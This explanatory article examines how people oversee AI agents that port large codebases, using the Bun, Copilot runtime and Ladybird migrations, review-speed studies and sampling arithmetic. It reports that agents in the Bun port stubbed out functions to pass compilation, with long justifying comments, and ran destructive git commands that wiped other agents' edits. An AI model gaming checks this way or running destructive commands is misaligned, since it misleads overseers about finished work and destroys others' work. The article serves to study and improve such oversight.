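# Overseeing AI agents that rewrite whole codebases

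## What these migrations are and why nobody reads them in full

A code migration moves an existing program to another programming language, framework, platform or build system while keeping its behaviour the same. Developers migrate a program when its current foundation causes problems, for example because it is slow or allows too many crashes. Moving the whole codebase, meaning all of the program's source text, is a *wholesale migration*, and the new version is a *port*. For a large program, this used to take a team a year or more. During 2026, software companies began to have AI agents write the new code, which cut the time to months, weeks or even days. These agents are models that work through a task by themselves, editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. The resulting changes can be up to a million lines long. People still decide whether to accept them and are responsible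 for them afterwards, but they don't read all of the code before deciding.

### From one character to a million lines

The vocabulary comes from the routine that developers follow for much smaller changes. Suppose an online shop waives the delivery charge on orders above 50 euros, and the owner wants orders of exactly 50 euros to qualify too. A developer edits one line of the program:

```diff
-  if order_total > 50:
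+  if order_total >= 50:
       delivery = 0
```

This listing of removed and added lines is a *diff*. The developer submits it as a *pull request*, a proposal to change the main copy of the code, and a colleague reads it. Meanwhile, servers build the program with the new line and run its *test suite*, a set of small checks that each compare the program's result for some input with the expected one (an order of 50 euros should ship free, an order of 49 should not). Developers call this automatic run *continuous integration*, or CI. If the colleague approves and the tests pass, the developer *merges* the pull request, which adds the new line to the main code.

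Suppose that orders paid with a gift card got the right delivery charge yesterday and get the wrong one today. This is a *regression*, something that worked in the old version but fails in the new one. To know that the charge is wrong, we need a source for the right one, which testers call an *oracle*. For the 50-euro rule, the oracle is what the owner wants, which nobody could have worked out from the old program because it charges for delivery at exactly 50 euros.

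The colleague can judge this diff in under a minute, mostly because the rest of the program worked yesterday and has not changed. A port to another language leaves no code unchanged. The diff shows every line of the new version as an addition, without distinguishing the lines that alter the program's behaviour from those that reproduce it.

The best documented case is Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software that has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, ported it from the language Zig to the language Rust in May 2026. Zig leaves it to the programmer to release memory at the right moment, and mistakes in doing so had regularly caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source text into a runnable program, rejects many such mistakes. The pull request added 1,009,272 lines, as Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*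 (2026), and the agents took 11 days to complete it. Reading every added line in that time would have meant reading 64 lines a minute without sleeping, with no time left to compare them with the half a million lines of Zig. Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original. For the rest, he checked whether the agents that reviewed the work were catching the discrepancies. Danjou, a developer who moved a smaller tool to Rust one command at a time, objects that a million lines in one pull request "is not something a human reviews, green checks or not".

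Cutting the change into pieces helps less than one might hope. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, moved the runtime of its Copilot coding assistant (the layer that runs sessions, tools and calls to the model) from TypeScript to Rust in 128 pull requests, with human review along the way, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The finished port has over 800,000 lines, so the average pull request must have brought in more than 6,000. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, heads one part of the article "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust". Smaller pull requests in great numbers come to the same thing. On 21 October 2026 nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 of them, about one per engineer every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day. Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every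 change, by Brekelmans's account in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), and the people concentrated on the riskier ones. (That day's work was not all migration, though the same team also moved its product's runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it.)

### Why rewriting had a bad name

In the late 1990s Netscape, maker of the best-known early web browser, decided to rewrite its code from scratch. It went almost three years without a major release while its market share collapsed. In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, Spolsky (2000) called rewriting code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, and developers still cite the essay when somebody proposes a rewrite.

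Spolsky argued that a company that rewrites its software spends money on code it already owns and has nothing new to ship for years. He argued that it also loses the knowledge built into the old code. That code looks ugly because it has collected bug fixes, such as one for computers without Internet Explorer and another for users who pull out the floppy disk halfway through. Each of those bugs took weeks of real use to surface, even though the fix may be only a couple of characters long. Spolsky thought programmers underrate the loss because "It's harder to read code than to write it", so they mistake code they can't easily read for a mess.

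Delay also leads to more delay. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes the usual course: a team estimates nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old version, and the team has to port those too. With luck and a two-month feature freeze, it finishes in about 18 months. Sumner writes that rewrites are historically "a terrible idea". He thinks Bun's would have taken three engineers with full knowledge of the code about a year, with no bug or security fixes in the meantime, and that nobody would ever have done it.

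The argument about time mostly no longer applies when agents do the work. If a port takes 11 days, the old version hardly changes in the meantime. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) counts 135 releases that GitHub shipped during the Copilot port, and puts the lead engineer's own share of the work at roughly three weeks. That engineer, Stephen Toub, estimates that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

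Failed attempts are also easier to recover from now. Mike Krieger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents port an internal tool from start to finish, then discarded the output, revised the instructions and ran everything again, keeping only the third attempt. Anthropic (2026) concludes that the worst case now is deleting the branch and starting over, but this applies only to failures somebody notices. It is worse if a port passes its tests, goes into use and turns out months later to lack one of Spolsky's two-character repairs.

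The argument about knowledge applies more to some kinds of port than to others. Sumner had the agents translate file by file and keep the old structure, so an odd-looking repair in the Zig should reappear in the Rust, even if nobody remembers the reason for it. Spolsky was attacking programmers who start again from an empty file. Krieger's port was a redesign, so it is closer to what Spolsky attacked. Danjou doesn't think the distinction holds for very large changes, because a port made in one shot turns back into a rewrite, with the old problems plus "a model's confident mistakes". That seems too strong for a line-by-line translation, where the agent has the old repairs in front of it as it writes, but it is a fair description of what a human reader could confirm. Agents have made code much easier to write but have done much less for the people who must read it, so the gap that Spolsky complained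 about has widened.

### What the ports of 2026 cost

The table lists four ports from 2026: Bun, Copilot, Krieger's tool, and parts of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes steering the agents through hundreds of small prompts. The Copilot figures come from *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and model makers charge by the token.

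| Port | Size | Time | Pull requests | Token cost | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig without comments; diff of +1,009,272 lines | 11 days | 1 | about $165,000 at list prices | Sumner, an employee of Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model used |
| Copilot runtime, TypeScript to Rust | over 800,000 lines of Rust | about 14.5 weeks | 128 | about $120,000 | Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot |
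| Internal tool at Anthropic, Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | a weekend | not published | 27 million tokens for the main part | Anthropic, about its own employee and its own model |
| Parts of Ladybird's JavaScript engine, C++ to Rust | about 25,000 lines of Rust | about two weeks | not published | not published | Kling, Ladybird's founder, who used tools from two AI companies |

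Three of the four reports come from companies that sell the AI tools used in the port. Jovanović, Downie and Engineer's Codex repeat numbers for Copilot, but each draws on Toub, so they add no independent confirmation. Anyone can check Bun's line counts and dates because its code is public, but the savings are harder to verify. Nobody also ported Bun by hand for comparison, so "three engineers for a year" is a guess by the man who ported it with agents. Anthropic gives no source for its figure for the old price of a million-line migration, $3 million to $4 million over four years. Kling, who doesn't sell a model, reports by far the slowest pace, under 2,000 lines a day compared with about 90,000 for Bun, but still estimates that the same work would have taken several months by hand.

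The two sizes aren't directly comparable, because Bun's 535,496 lines are the old code and Copilot's 800,000 are the new. By July 2026 the Rust version of Bun had about 780,000 lines, which makes the two ports nearly equal in size. In both cases the tokens cost between 15 and 21 cents per line of Rust. For Bun, that price covers only the work before the merge. It leaves out salaries, test machines and later work, including 11 rounds of security review by an AI tool. An outside team would pay the full token price, but Anthropic paid less. Gergely points out that the company sells tokens at a margin, and Willison (2026) notes that its employees don't pay for theirs.

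Krieger's figure of a weekend is the least trustworthy. Anthropic also describes a later stage, longer than a weekend by itself, in which Claude spent four nights in a row running tests it had devised and fixing what broke.

Engineer's Codex mentions other rewrites but doesn't give their sizes or token costs. Six engineers at Shopify rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks, and X replaced its whole web app in under six months with the help of agents.

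### What an overseer has to find out

A person who must accept or reject one of these changes without reading it in full needs to establish three things: whether the old code was really replaced, whether the new code behaves the same way, and whether people can maintain it. A good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

An overseer needs to check that a migration has actually replaced the old code. During the Bun port, agents told to get every part of the code to compile began replacing troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do none of the work. Sumner noticed this and tightened the rules. Tests can similarly exist without being run, and before merging he verified by hand that CI was not skipping them. The overseer also needs to know which code was meant to be replaced, in order to distinguish code kept deliberately from code that was forgotten. When GitHub (2026) announced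 in August that Copilot's command-line tool now ran on the Rust runtime, it added that the terminal interface remained in TypeScript, and Ladybird keeps its C++ engine alongside the new Rust.

Correct behaviour is much easier to define for a migration than for new software. Whoever builds something new has to decide what counts as right, as the shop owner did, but in a migration anyone can run the old program to see what it does with a given input. Anthropic gives this as a main reason why migrations suit agents. The old code serves as the specification and the existing tests check the results, so agents can work for days without a person judging each one. Bun's test suite was unusually well suited to this because it is written in a third language, TypeScript, and so did not have to change when the code moved from Zig to Rust. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks.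 In most projects the tests are in the same language as the program and call internal functions that will not exist in the port. Krieger had Claude write a script that ran both versions through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results.

The old program is still a flawed oracle, partly because it is sometimes wrong. Sumner ported Bun to get rid of bugs, and counts 128 that occur in the last Zig version but not in the Rust one. One of Bun's tests expected an error when the program read a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less working memory, so it read the file without trouble and failed the test. Somebody has to decide whether each such difference is a fault or an improvement. Inputs that nobody thinks of trying are a worse problem. Engineer's Codex calls the old system's hidden behaviour "exactly what agents miss", and Bun still had 19 known regressions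 after the merge, despite all those checks.

A port also changes everything at once. If gift cards stop working after the one-line change in the shop, the developer looks at that line. After a port, the fault could be in any of a million lines, and comparing the output with the old program's can show that it is wrong but not where the fault lies. A mistaken translation rule also affects every file the agents apply it to. Before the full run, Sumner tried the rules on three of Bun's 1,448 files. According to Anthropic, that trial exposed two critical problems that would otherwise have spread to all the rest.

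Comparing the new program with the old one can't show whether people will be able to maintain the result, since two programs can behave identically but differ greatly in how hard they are to repair. Sumner maintains that anyone who understood the Zig will understand the Rust, because the Rust follows it so closely. Kling is more open about the drawbacks of such closeness, saying that the new code looks translated, isn't how a Rust programmer would write it, and will need a clean-up once the C++ version can be removed. Danjou says in the title of his post, in effect, that he shipped Rust and can't write it, but his tool was small and he moved it one command at a time. Gergely expects a port on Bun's scale to succeed only with an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who already knows the codebase very well.

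## How much of a change a human reviewer can check

Sumner read parts of Bun's port alongside the original code and left the rest to agents. Long before agents wrote code, software engineers were measuring how fast people can read it and how many faults they find.

### What studies of human review found

The reading speed that developers quote most comes from a study at Cisco, the maker of network equipment. Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, analysed 2,500 reviews by about 50 developers, covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour reported fewer defects per thousand lines than the average in 87% of cases. Cohen advised reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Cohen's company, SmartBear, sells software for code review. The study counted only the defects that reviewers reported,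 so it doesn't show how many defects careful reviewers miss.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed developers at Microsoft, surveyed about a thousand managers and programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Most people said they reviewed code to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. About twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

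*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) draws on the logs of nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines, at least three quarters of changes had a single reviewer, and developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. Google's developers are happy with code review at this scale.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites another study at Microsoft, in which the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. It also cites studies that found more defects after release in code reviewed by few people or by people without experience of it. These are correlations, but they suggest that human review does some good even though most comments aren't about bugs.

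### How long a million lines take

At 400 lines an hour, near the top of what Cohen's data support, Bun's 1,009,272 added lines of Rust would take about 2,520 hours to read. Someone reading four hours a day, a generous assumption, would need about 630 working days, or two and a half years. To judge whether each function still does what it did, the reader also needs the original Zig, whose 535,496 lines add another 1,340 hours. Ten people could read both versions in a little under 100 working days, but the old program would keep changing in the meantime, which is the problem that used to make rewrites so slow. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, reading the Rust alone would cost about $252,000, one and a half times the list price of the tokens that produced it.

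Ordinary changes are far smaller, though they are growing. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request at the companies it tracks grew from 44 lines in June 2025 to 72 in June 2026. Agents don't always produce more than people can read. Microsoft merged 535 pull requests by its Copilot agent in ten months into the main repository of .NET, a platform that many business programs run on. They added about 95,000 lines and removed 31,000, which a team can read in 315 hours.

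| Change | Lines | Reading time at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Median change at Google | 24 | 4 minutes |
| Median pull request in DX's data | 72 | 11 minutes |
| Average merged agent change in .NET's repository | about 235 | 35 minutes |
| Average pull request in the Copilot port | over 6,000 | more than 15 hours |
| Bun's port | 1,009,272 | about 2,520 hours |

Agents can also write new software faster than people can review it. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers whose agents produced about a million lines of code in five months, through some 1,500 pull requests. To read all of it between them, each engineer would have had to spend nearly eight hours every working day.

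### What people do with agents' pull requests

Researchers can now study how people review agents' work in public projects, using 932,791 pull requests by five agents that Li, Zhang and Hassan collected from GitHub (*AIDev*, 2026). Many studies use the curated part of this dataset, which has 33,596 requests from 2,807 projects, each bookmarked by more than 100 people. These are ordinary changes. A typical request has about 200 lines in Farrag's data, which builds on the same collection, so Bun's diff is about 5,000 times as large. The studies therefore show how people handle agents' code when they can still read all of it.

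Larger pull requests are slightly less likely to be merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared the 71% of requests that maintainers merged with the rest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged request, the unmerged one is larger about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Failed automated checks distinguished the two groups somewhat better. The paper also says that each extra line lowers the odds of merging by about 1%, but its coefficient gives about 0.3% per thousand lines. OpenAI's Codex supplied 65% of these requests and had the highest merge rate, so comparing all requests together partly compares agents. *The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) examined how the size of a change relates to merging and to friction in review. According to Farrag's summary, size counted against the request for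 every agent. *AgenticFlict* (2026) reports that larger requests also conflict more often with other people's edits to the same lines.

The size of a pull request is a poor guide to how much work it will cause, since a large change may be routine and a small one may raise a hard design question. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on what a maintainer can see when a request arrives, such as its description, its length and the number of files. The models predicted acceptance well, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Where maintainers merge 71% of requests, a model that always predicts acceptance already scores 0.83. The models were much worse at predicting the number of comments and the time to merging. Results also vary by agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software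 Development?* (2026) found that requests by four of five agents drew more comments than people's own. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that acceptance was associated mainly with the size of the change and its commits for Copilot, but with the discussion for another agent, Devin.

Few pull requests are rejected because someone read the code and found it wrong. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected requests and could still access 562. Of these, 228 had received no meaningful human response, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 had failed automated builds or tests. Only 34 (6%) were rejected mainly because the code was incorrect or incomplete. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked only at pull requests with human comments.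 They found clear failures by the agent in 126 of 353 rejections, but this count included failing tests. They could find no reason for another 117.

Reviewers seldom seem to have the agent fix faults before they accept a request. Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged requests, and in 288 of them (79%) they saw no reviewer ask for a revision or add a correction. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 requests by Copilot. Where people did intervene, the median was two rounds. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a single developer read, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of the requests in a dataset from mid-2025.

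Farrag found that 30% of agents' pull requests received a review thread, the same share as people's. Light review was already normal, and the data don't record reviewers who read carefully and found nothing to say, so a missing thread doesn't show that nobody checked the code. A lack of comments doesn't get agents' work merged, either. Nachuma and Zibran, in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), found that a reviewer's engagement was the factor most closely associated with merging.

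When people do comment on agents' pull requests, they discuss correctness more than Microsoft's reviewers did in 2013. Farrag cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann that sorted these comments into twelve themes. The most common theme was whether the code worked, ahead of restructuring, documentation and style. However, a language model sorted the comments, and the researchers checked its labels against only one person's.

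### What reading a sample can show

If nobody can read the whole port, people can read some files chosen at random and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose that a share p of the files contains a fault. A randomly drawn file is clean with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes a clean sample just 5% likely:

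(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, p comes out at roughly 3/n.

Bun had 1,448 files to port. If reviewers check a random 300 of them and find no faults, the rule of three (3/n) gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of bad files, or 14 files. The exact bound is slightly lower because the sample covers a fifth of the files, but up to 12 bad files could remain. If Bun's added lines are spread evenly over the files, the sample contains about 209,000 lines, which would take one person 131 days to review at four hours a day.

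The calculation also holds only if readers never miss a fault. If they notice the fault in only half of the bad files they open, each draw exposes a fault with probability p/2, so the bound doubles to 6/n. Finding no faults in 300 files is then compatible with up to 2% of all files being bad, or about 29 files. The detection rate of one half is assumed, and none of the studies above measured the real rate for translated code. If it is one fifth, the bound is 5%.

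A single faulty file among the 1,448 has a 21% chance of being in the sample. A 95% chance would require reading 95% of the files, so sampling saves almost no reading if one fault could do serious damage. Bun had 19 known regressions after the merge. If each came from a different file and was recognisable there, perfect reviewers would have found about four of them in the 300-file sample.

Random sampling can also miss faults that are clustered in a few files. Suppose that all the serious faults are in five files that handle simultaneous network connections. A random sample of 300 files misses all five 31% of the time. The reviewers then report that at most 1% of files are bad, which is true but doesn't reflect how many faults those files contain or what the faults can do. Some faults arise only from how files work together. One file may start returning a length in bytes while another still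 expects characters, and a reviewer who reads only one of the two files will see nothing wrong.

Sampling is much better at finding mistakes that the agents repeat across many files. If a wrong translation rule has spoiled a tenth of the files, a random sample of 30 will include an example 96% of the time. This is why Sumner's trial on three files was worth doing, even though more than half of the rest could still have been bad if all three were clean. A reviewer who finds a fault should therefore look for its cause and search every other file for the same pattern, rather than repair that one file and report the sample as clean. If a sample of 300 files contains one fault, the upper bound on the share of faulty files is about 1.6%, or 23 files, unless the search clears the others.

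### Choosing what to read by risk

Reviewers can instead read the parts where a fault would do the most harm. InfoQ (2026) quotes engineers at Rootly, which makes software for handling outages. They now judge a diff by its "blast radius", meaning how much breaks if the change is wrong, rather than by its size. A port's blast radius is the whole program, so its reviewers have to judge the blast radius of each part separately.

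Security boundaries, the code that accepts data from strangers or decides what a user may do, are an obvious place to start. Ordinary tests mostly check expected uses, so they can miss the unexpected ones an attacker would try. Data formats come next because errors in stored data remain after the code is reverted. If the new version of the online shop stores prices in cents where the old one stored euros, going back to the old version doesn't repair the orders already saved.

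Code that handles money deserves human review because small errors repeat on every order without causing a crash. Python's standard rounding function turns 2.5 into 2, while JavaScript's turns it into 3, so a literal translation from one language to the other can change a bill. Concurrent code, which does several things at once, is also a usual candidate for review. If two customers try to buy the last item at the same instant, whether both succeed depends on timing that a test may not reproduce in a thousand runs.

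If such code made up 5% of Bun's port, one person could read it in about 126 hours, or a little over six weeks at four hours a day. That is a realistic amount of work for a product that millions of people use.

The team behind Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, always reads this way. On the day its nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, each was responsible for about 135. At DX's median of 72 lines per pull request, each engineer would have needed 24 hours to read them. Brekelmans describes how the team divided the work instead. The engineers wrote the specifications and set the limits on architecture and security. They read the riskier changes, those that affected the running service, and those on which the automated checks or the reviewing agents disagreed. The agents could propose changes but could not decide what was allowed.

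Using disagreement between checkers as a signal is clever because it takes no human time until two checkers differ. It fails when both make the same mistake, which is quite possible if they are built on similar models. The count of 1,211 merges in a day doesn't measure how many of those changes were wrong.

Reading by risk has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which code is risky before reading it. The bug fixes that Spolsky worried about were often a couple of characters in unremarkable code, and a list of sensitive modules would have missed most of them. Checking the high-risk files also can't bound the share of bad files among the rest, because the checked files weren't drawn at random. I expect most teams would do better to read all of the high-risk code and a random sample of the code they classed as harmless. Finding no faults in sixty randomly chosen files from the harmless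 group would put the share of bad ones there below about 5%, while finding a serious fault would show that the classification was wrong.

### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further and argues that most changes should need no human reader. The paper reports no new experiment. It argues that agents can serve each of the goals researchers have found in code review (finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes) faster and more cheaply. It also argues against the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must approve it. It objects that people approve plausible code with subtle errors because it looks right and passes its tests, and that the review queue grows as agents get faster. It adds that the hours spent on review stay the same while agents leave fewer and fewer defects for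 people to find.

Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. The Cowork team does something similar. It is less clear how the proposal applies to a port. Monperrus lists refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour) among the routine work that agents can sign off. A port is also meant to preserve behaviour, but it puts the whole program at risk.

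The claim that human review can't keep up is the best supported. The arithmetic for Bun supports it, and so does *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which found that large gains in writing code shrink before release because human work holds them up. The paper estimates how easily AI can substitute for that work at 0.25, where 0 means not at all and higher values mean more easily. But this estimate covers all the human work that goes into a release, including review.

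The evidence for the other claims is weaker. Monperrus supports the claim that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps by citing a 2015 paper, written before such agents existed. Monperrus also cites the Google study as showing that developers spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review, but the study's average of about three hours a week is closer to 8%. Finally, Monperrus calls agents' reviews deterministic, but when a language model judged pull requests in *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), individual verdicts changed between identical runs.

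In the 2015 paper, Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft say that code reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep kind, and that reviews are mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. If they are right, agents that are better at finding bugs replace the least important part of review. Monperrus answers that agents can explain any change on demand. But somebody has to ask for the explanation and read it, whereas a required review makes at least one colleague look at the code. Monperrus admits that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

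Reviewers can also pass knowledge to the author. Farrag examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the project outside the change, such as an existing function that the agent could have used. The method misses many such references, so the real share is probably higher. The odds of such a comment rose by about a third with every tenfold increase in the number of code files. These comments may not reflect inside knowledge, since project members made them no more often than outsiders did. They probably matter less in a file-by-file port than in a redesign like Krieger's, because in a port the old code already determines which function calls which.

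Monperrus concedes that an agent may approve code it doesn't understand, may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote it, and may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the code. The proposed remedy for the first problem is to require several independent agents to agree. Suppliers are already moving toward review by agents. GitHub announced in August, in *Copilot code review* (2026), that its reviewing agent now accepts very large pull requests and those written by bots.

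Reviewers who no longer read the code have to judge the evidence that others have checked it, which is a separate skill. A change to one function needs a test of that function, while a change to the interface between two parts needs a test that runs both together. Dautovi and Wu had two people label 25 pull requests by whether they contained the right kind of evidence. The two labelers' agreement scored 0.154, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

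## Setting the rules for the agents and dividing the work

Someone who can't read a million lines of output can still read the instructions given to the agents, which are far shorter. One sentence in a translation guide can affect every file of a port. The person running the migration also decides how to divide the work, which commands the agents may use, when a task counts as finished and how much of the old program each merge replaces. Good decisions here prevent faults that a reviewer would otherwise have to find one by one.

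### How Sumner ran the Bun port

Sumner used about 50 workflows to rewrite Bun. Each was a small program that started agents in a fixed pattern and repeated it until a list of tasks was empty. In the usual pattern, one agent did the task, two others looked for faults in the result, and another applied the corrections.

Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the conversation as a porting guide, PORTING.md. Sumner wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical transcription of the Zig, and he put off all restyling until after the release. This left the agents less room to invent things and let a person compare an old file with its new version side by side.

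Memory management needed its own document. Suppose one part of Bun holds a pointer to a buffer of network data. If that part owns the buffer, it has to free the memory when it finishes. If several parts share the buffer, the last one to finish has to free it. A part that only borrows the buffer must never free it. In Zig, the same kind of pointer can be used in all three cases, and the programmer has to remember which one applies. In Rust, the programmer normally specifies this in the code, where the compiler can check it.

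Sumner therefore had agents trace how the program used every field of every data structure and propose a *lifetime* for each, meaning how long the memory must stay valid. Two reviewing agents looked for flaws in each proposal, and the results went into a table, LIFETIMES.tsv. Another round of review looked for contradictions between the table and the guide, and Sumner read over the result himself. Dozens of agents were about to work at once without talking to each other, so they needed a shared record of these decisions. If two of them had each decided that their own file owned the same buffer, the program could have freed it twice and crashed.

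He then tried both documents on three of the 1,448 Zig files. A trial this small mostly catches common mistakes. If a mistake affects a tenth of all files, three files picked at random have only a 27% chance of including an example. Picking three very different files should work better than picking at random, and repeating the trial after each change to the guide takes little work.

A trial on three files also can't expose problems that arise only when many agents work together. About two minutes after Sumner started the agents on the full set, they began to overwrite each other's work. They were sharing one folder of the project's files, managed by git, the program that records the history of changes. The agents ran git commands that are ordinary for a developer working alone but, in a shared folder, affect everyone's edits. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all edits not yet committed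 (saved to the history), including other agents' unfinished edits. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings edits back. Then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which throws uncommitted edits away.

Giving every agent its own copy would have solved this, but Bun's repository is so big that the copies would have filled the disk. Sumner instead changed the instructions to forbid `git stash`, `git reset` and every other git command except one that committed a specific file. He also banned all slow commands, including Rust's build tool, cargo. The work resumed, but too slowly, so he split it across four working copies with 16 agents in each.

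The unit of work changed as the port progressed:

| Stage | Unit of work | What told the agents that something was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | one Zig file | reviewing agents with the original, the guide and the table |
| Compile | one module | the compiler's list of errors |
| Start up | one command, such as `bun test` | a record of where the program crashed |
| Pass tests | about 100 random test files at a time | the failing tests |

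At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 *crates*, modules that compile separately, so that it would build faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, but many parts of the Zig code did. One workflow decided and recorded where that code should go, and another moved it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, or 250 per agent.

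For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler's check once, saved the errors to a file and grouped them by source file. Agents fixed the errors from that list without running the compiler again, to avoid interfering with each other. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the port's public history, adds that the agents had written a 175-line program to map the dependencies among 96 crates, including circular ones. They got the crates to compile in order, starting with those that depended on no others. In this order, an agent working on a crate doesn't also have to deal with errors from the crates it depends on.

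A list of compiler errors works well as a task queue because an agent can't remove an item just by reporting success. But an agent can still remove one without doing the work, and agents did this by stubbing out functions. Sumner noticed that these workarounds came with suspiciously long comments. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

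As a general rule, when a fault kept recurring, he changed the instructions and had the agents redo the work rather than correct the code by hand. Correcting the code by hand fixes one file but leaves the instruction that will cause the same fault in the next. Redoing the work is also cheap. The whole port cost about $114 per Zig file at list prices, a little more than an hour of an engineer's time at the wage assumed earlier. But an agent doesn't write the same code twice, so a second run can introduce a new fault into a file that was already correct. The method also doesn't help with a mistake that occurs only once or a pattern that nobody has noticed.

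Written rules also depend on the agents obeying them. This became a problem when the agents began running Bun's tests, some of which start about 10,000 processes or use up all of a machine's network connections. Sumner decided that this "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit the memory and processor time that each run could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The ban on git commands had no such enforcement. If a forbidden command could destroy work or leak data, removing the agents' access to it is safer than asking them not to use it.

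### One switch or many steps

Sumner moved all of Bun at once. He had done the same in 2021, when he ported the code that became Bun from the language Go to Zig by hand. He objects to moving in steps because it "adds temporary code that you hope gets deleted eventually". Suppose the online shop moves its delivery charges to Rust while the basket stays in TypeScript. Every time the shop works out a total, extra code has to convert the basket into a form Rust can read and convert the answer back. A developer has to write and test this code, change it when the next piece moves, and remember to remove it at the end.

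GitHub accepted that drawback for the Copilot runtime. According to InfoQ, the old and new parts called each other through N-API, an interface that lets a JavaScript program use compiled code. About nine pull requests arrived each week, 128 in all, each replacing a piece of the TypeScript. Downie writes that the existing end-to-end tests ran against the replacement code throughout. If a test starts to fail after a merge, the team can first check the 6,000 or so lines it brought in. They can also undo that merge and keep the rest, at least until later pieces depend on it, whereas undoing Bun's merge would have meant giving up the whole port.

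GitHub also separated its agents more strictly. In a passage that Downie quotes, Toub explains that each session had its own working copy and its own branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the others until somebody merges it. Fifteen such sessions worked in parallel on one component, the code that coordinates Copilot's sessions. Agents that work this way can't overwrite each other's unfinished files, but they also can't see each other's changes, so conflicts appear only when somebody combines the branches. Jovanović points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the port and built the bindings through which other programs call the runtime, although GitHub had advertised the port as the achievement of "just one engineer and a team of agents".

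Speed explains much of the difference between the two choices. Bun's old version had only 11 days to change during the port. Copilot's team kept adding features for 14.5 weeks, and if Toub had switched all at once, he would have had to port all of those features at the end. Bun also had tests that could check the complete port from the outside, so Sumner had less need to run a half-converted program to see whether the work was going well.

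A team that switches to the new code all at once finds out late if its approach is wrong, whereas moving in steps would reveal the problem with the first piece. Bun's port first went through CI about four days after the agents began translating, and 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number was down to 23. If it had stayed near 972, Sumner would have learned only then that the approach was wrong, with most of a million lines already written.

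Kling divided the work a third way when porting part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine to Rust. Kling started with the stages that read JavaScript and turn it into simple instructions, because they are fairly self-contained and have extensive tests (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kling personally chose which pieces to move and when, and set the style of the new Rust code. This gave Kling far more control over each piece than Sumner had, but it was much slower.

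### "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines"

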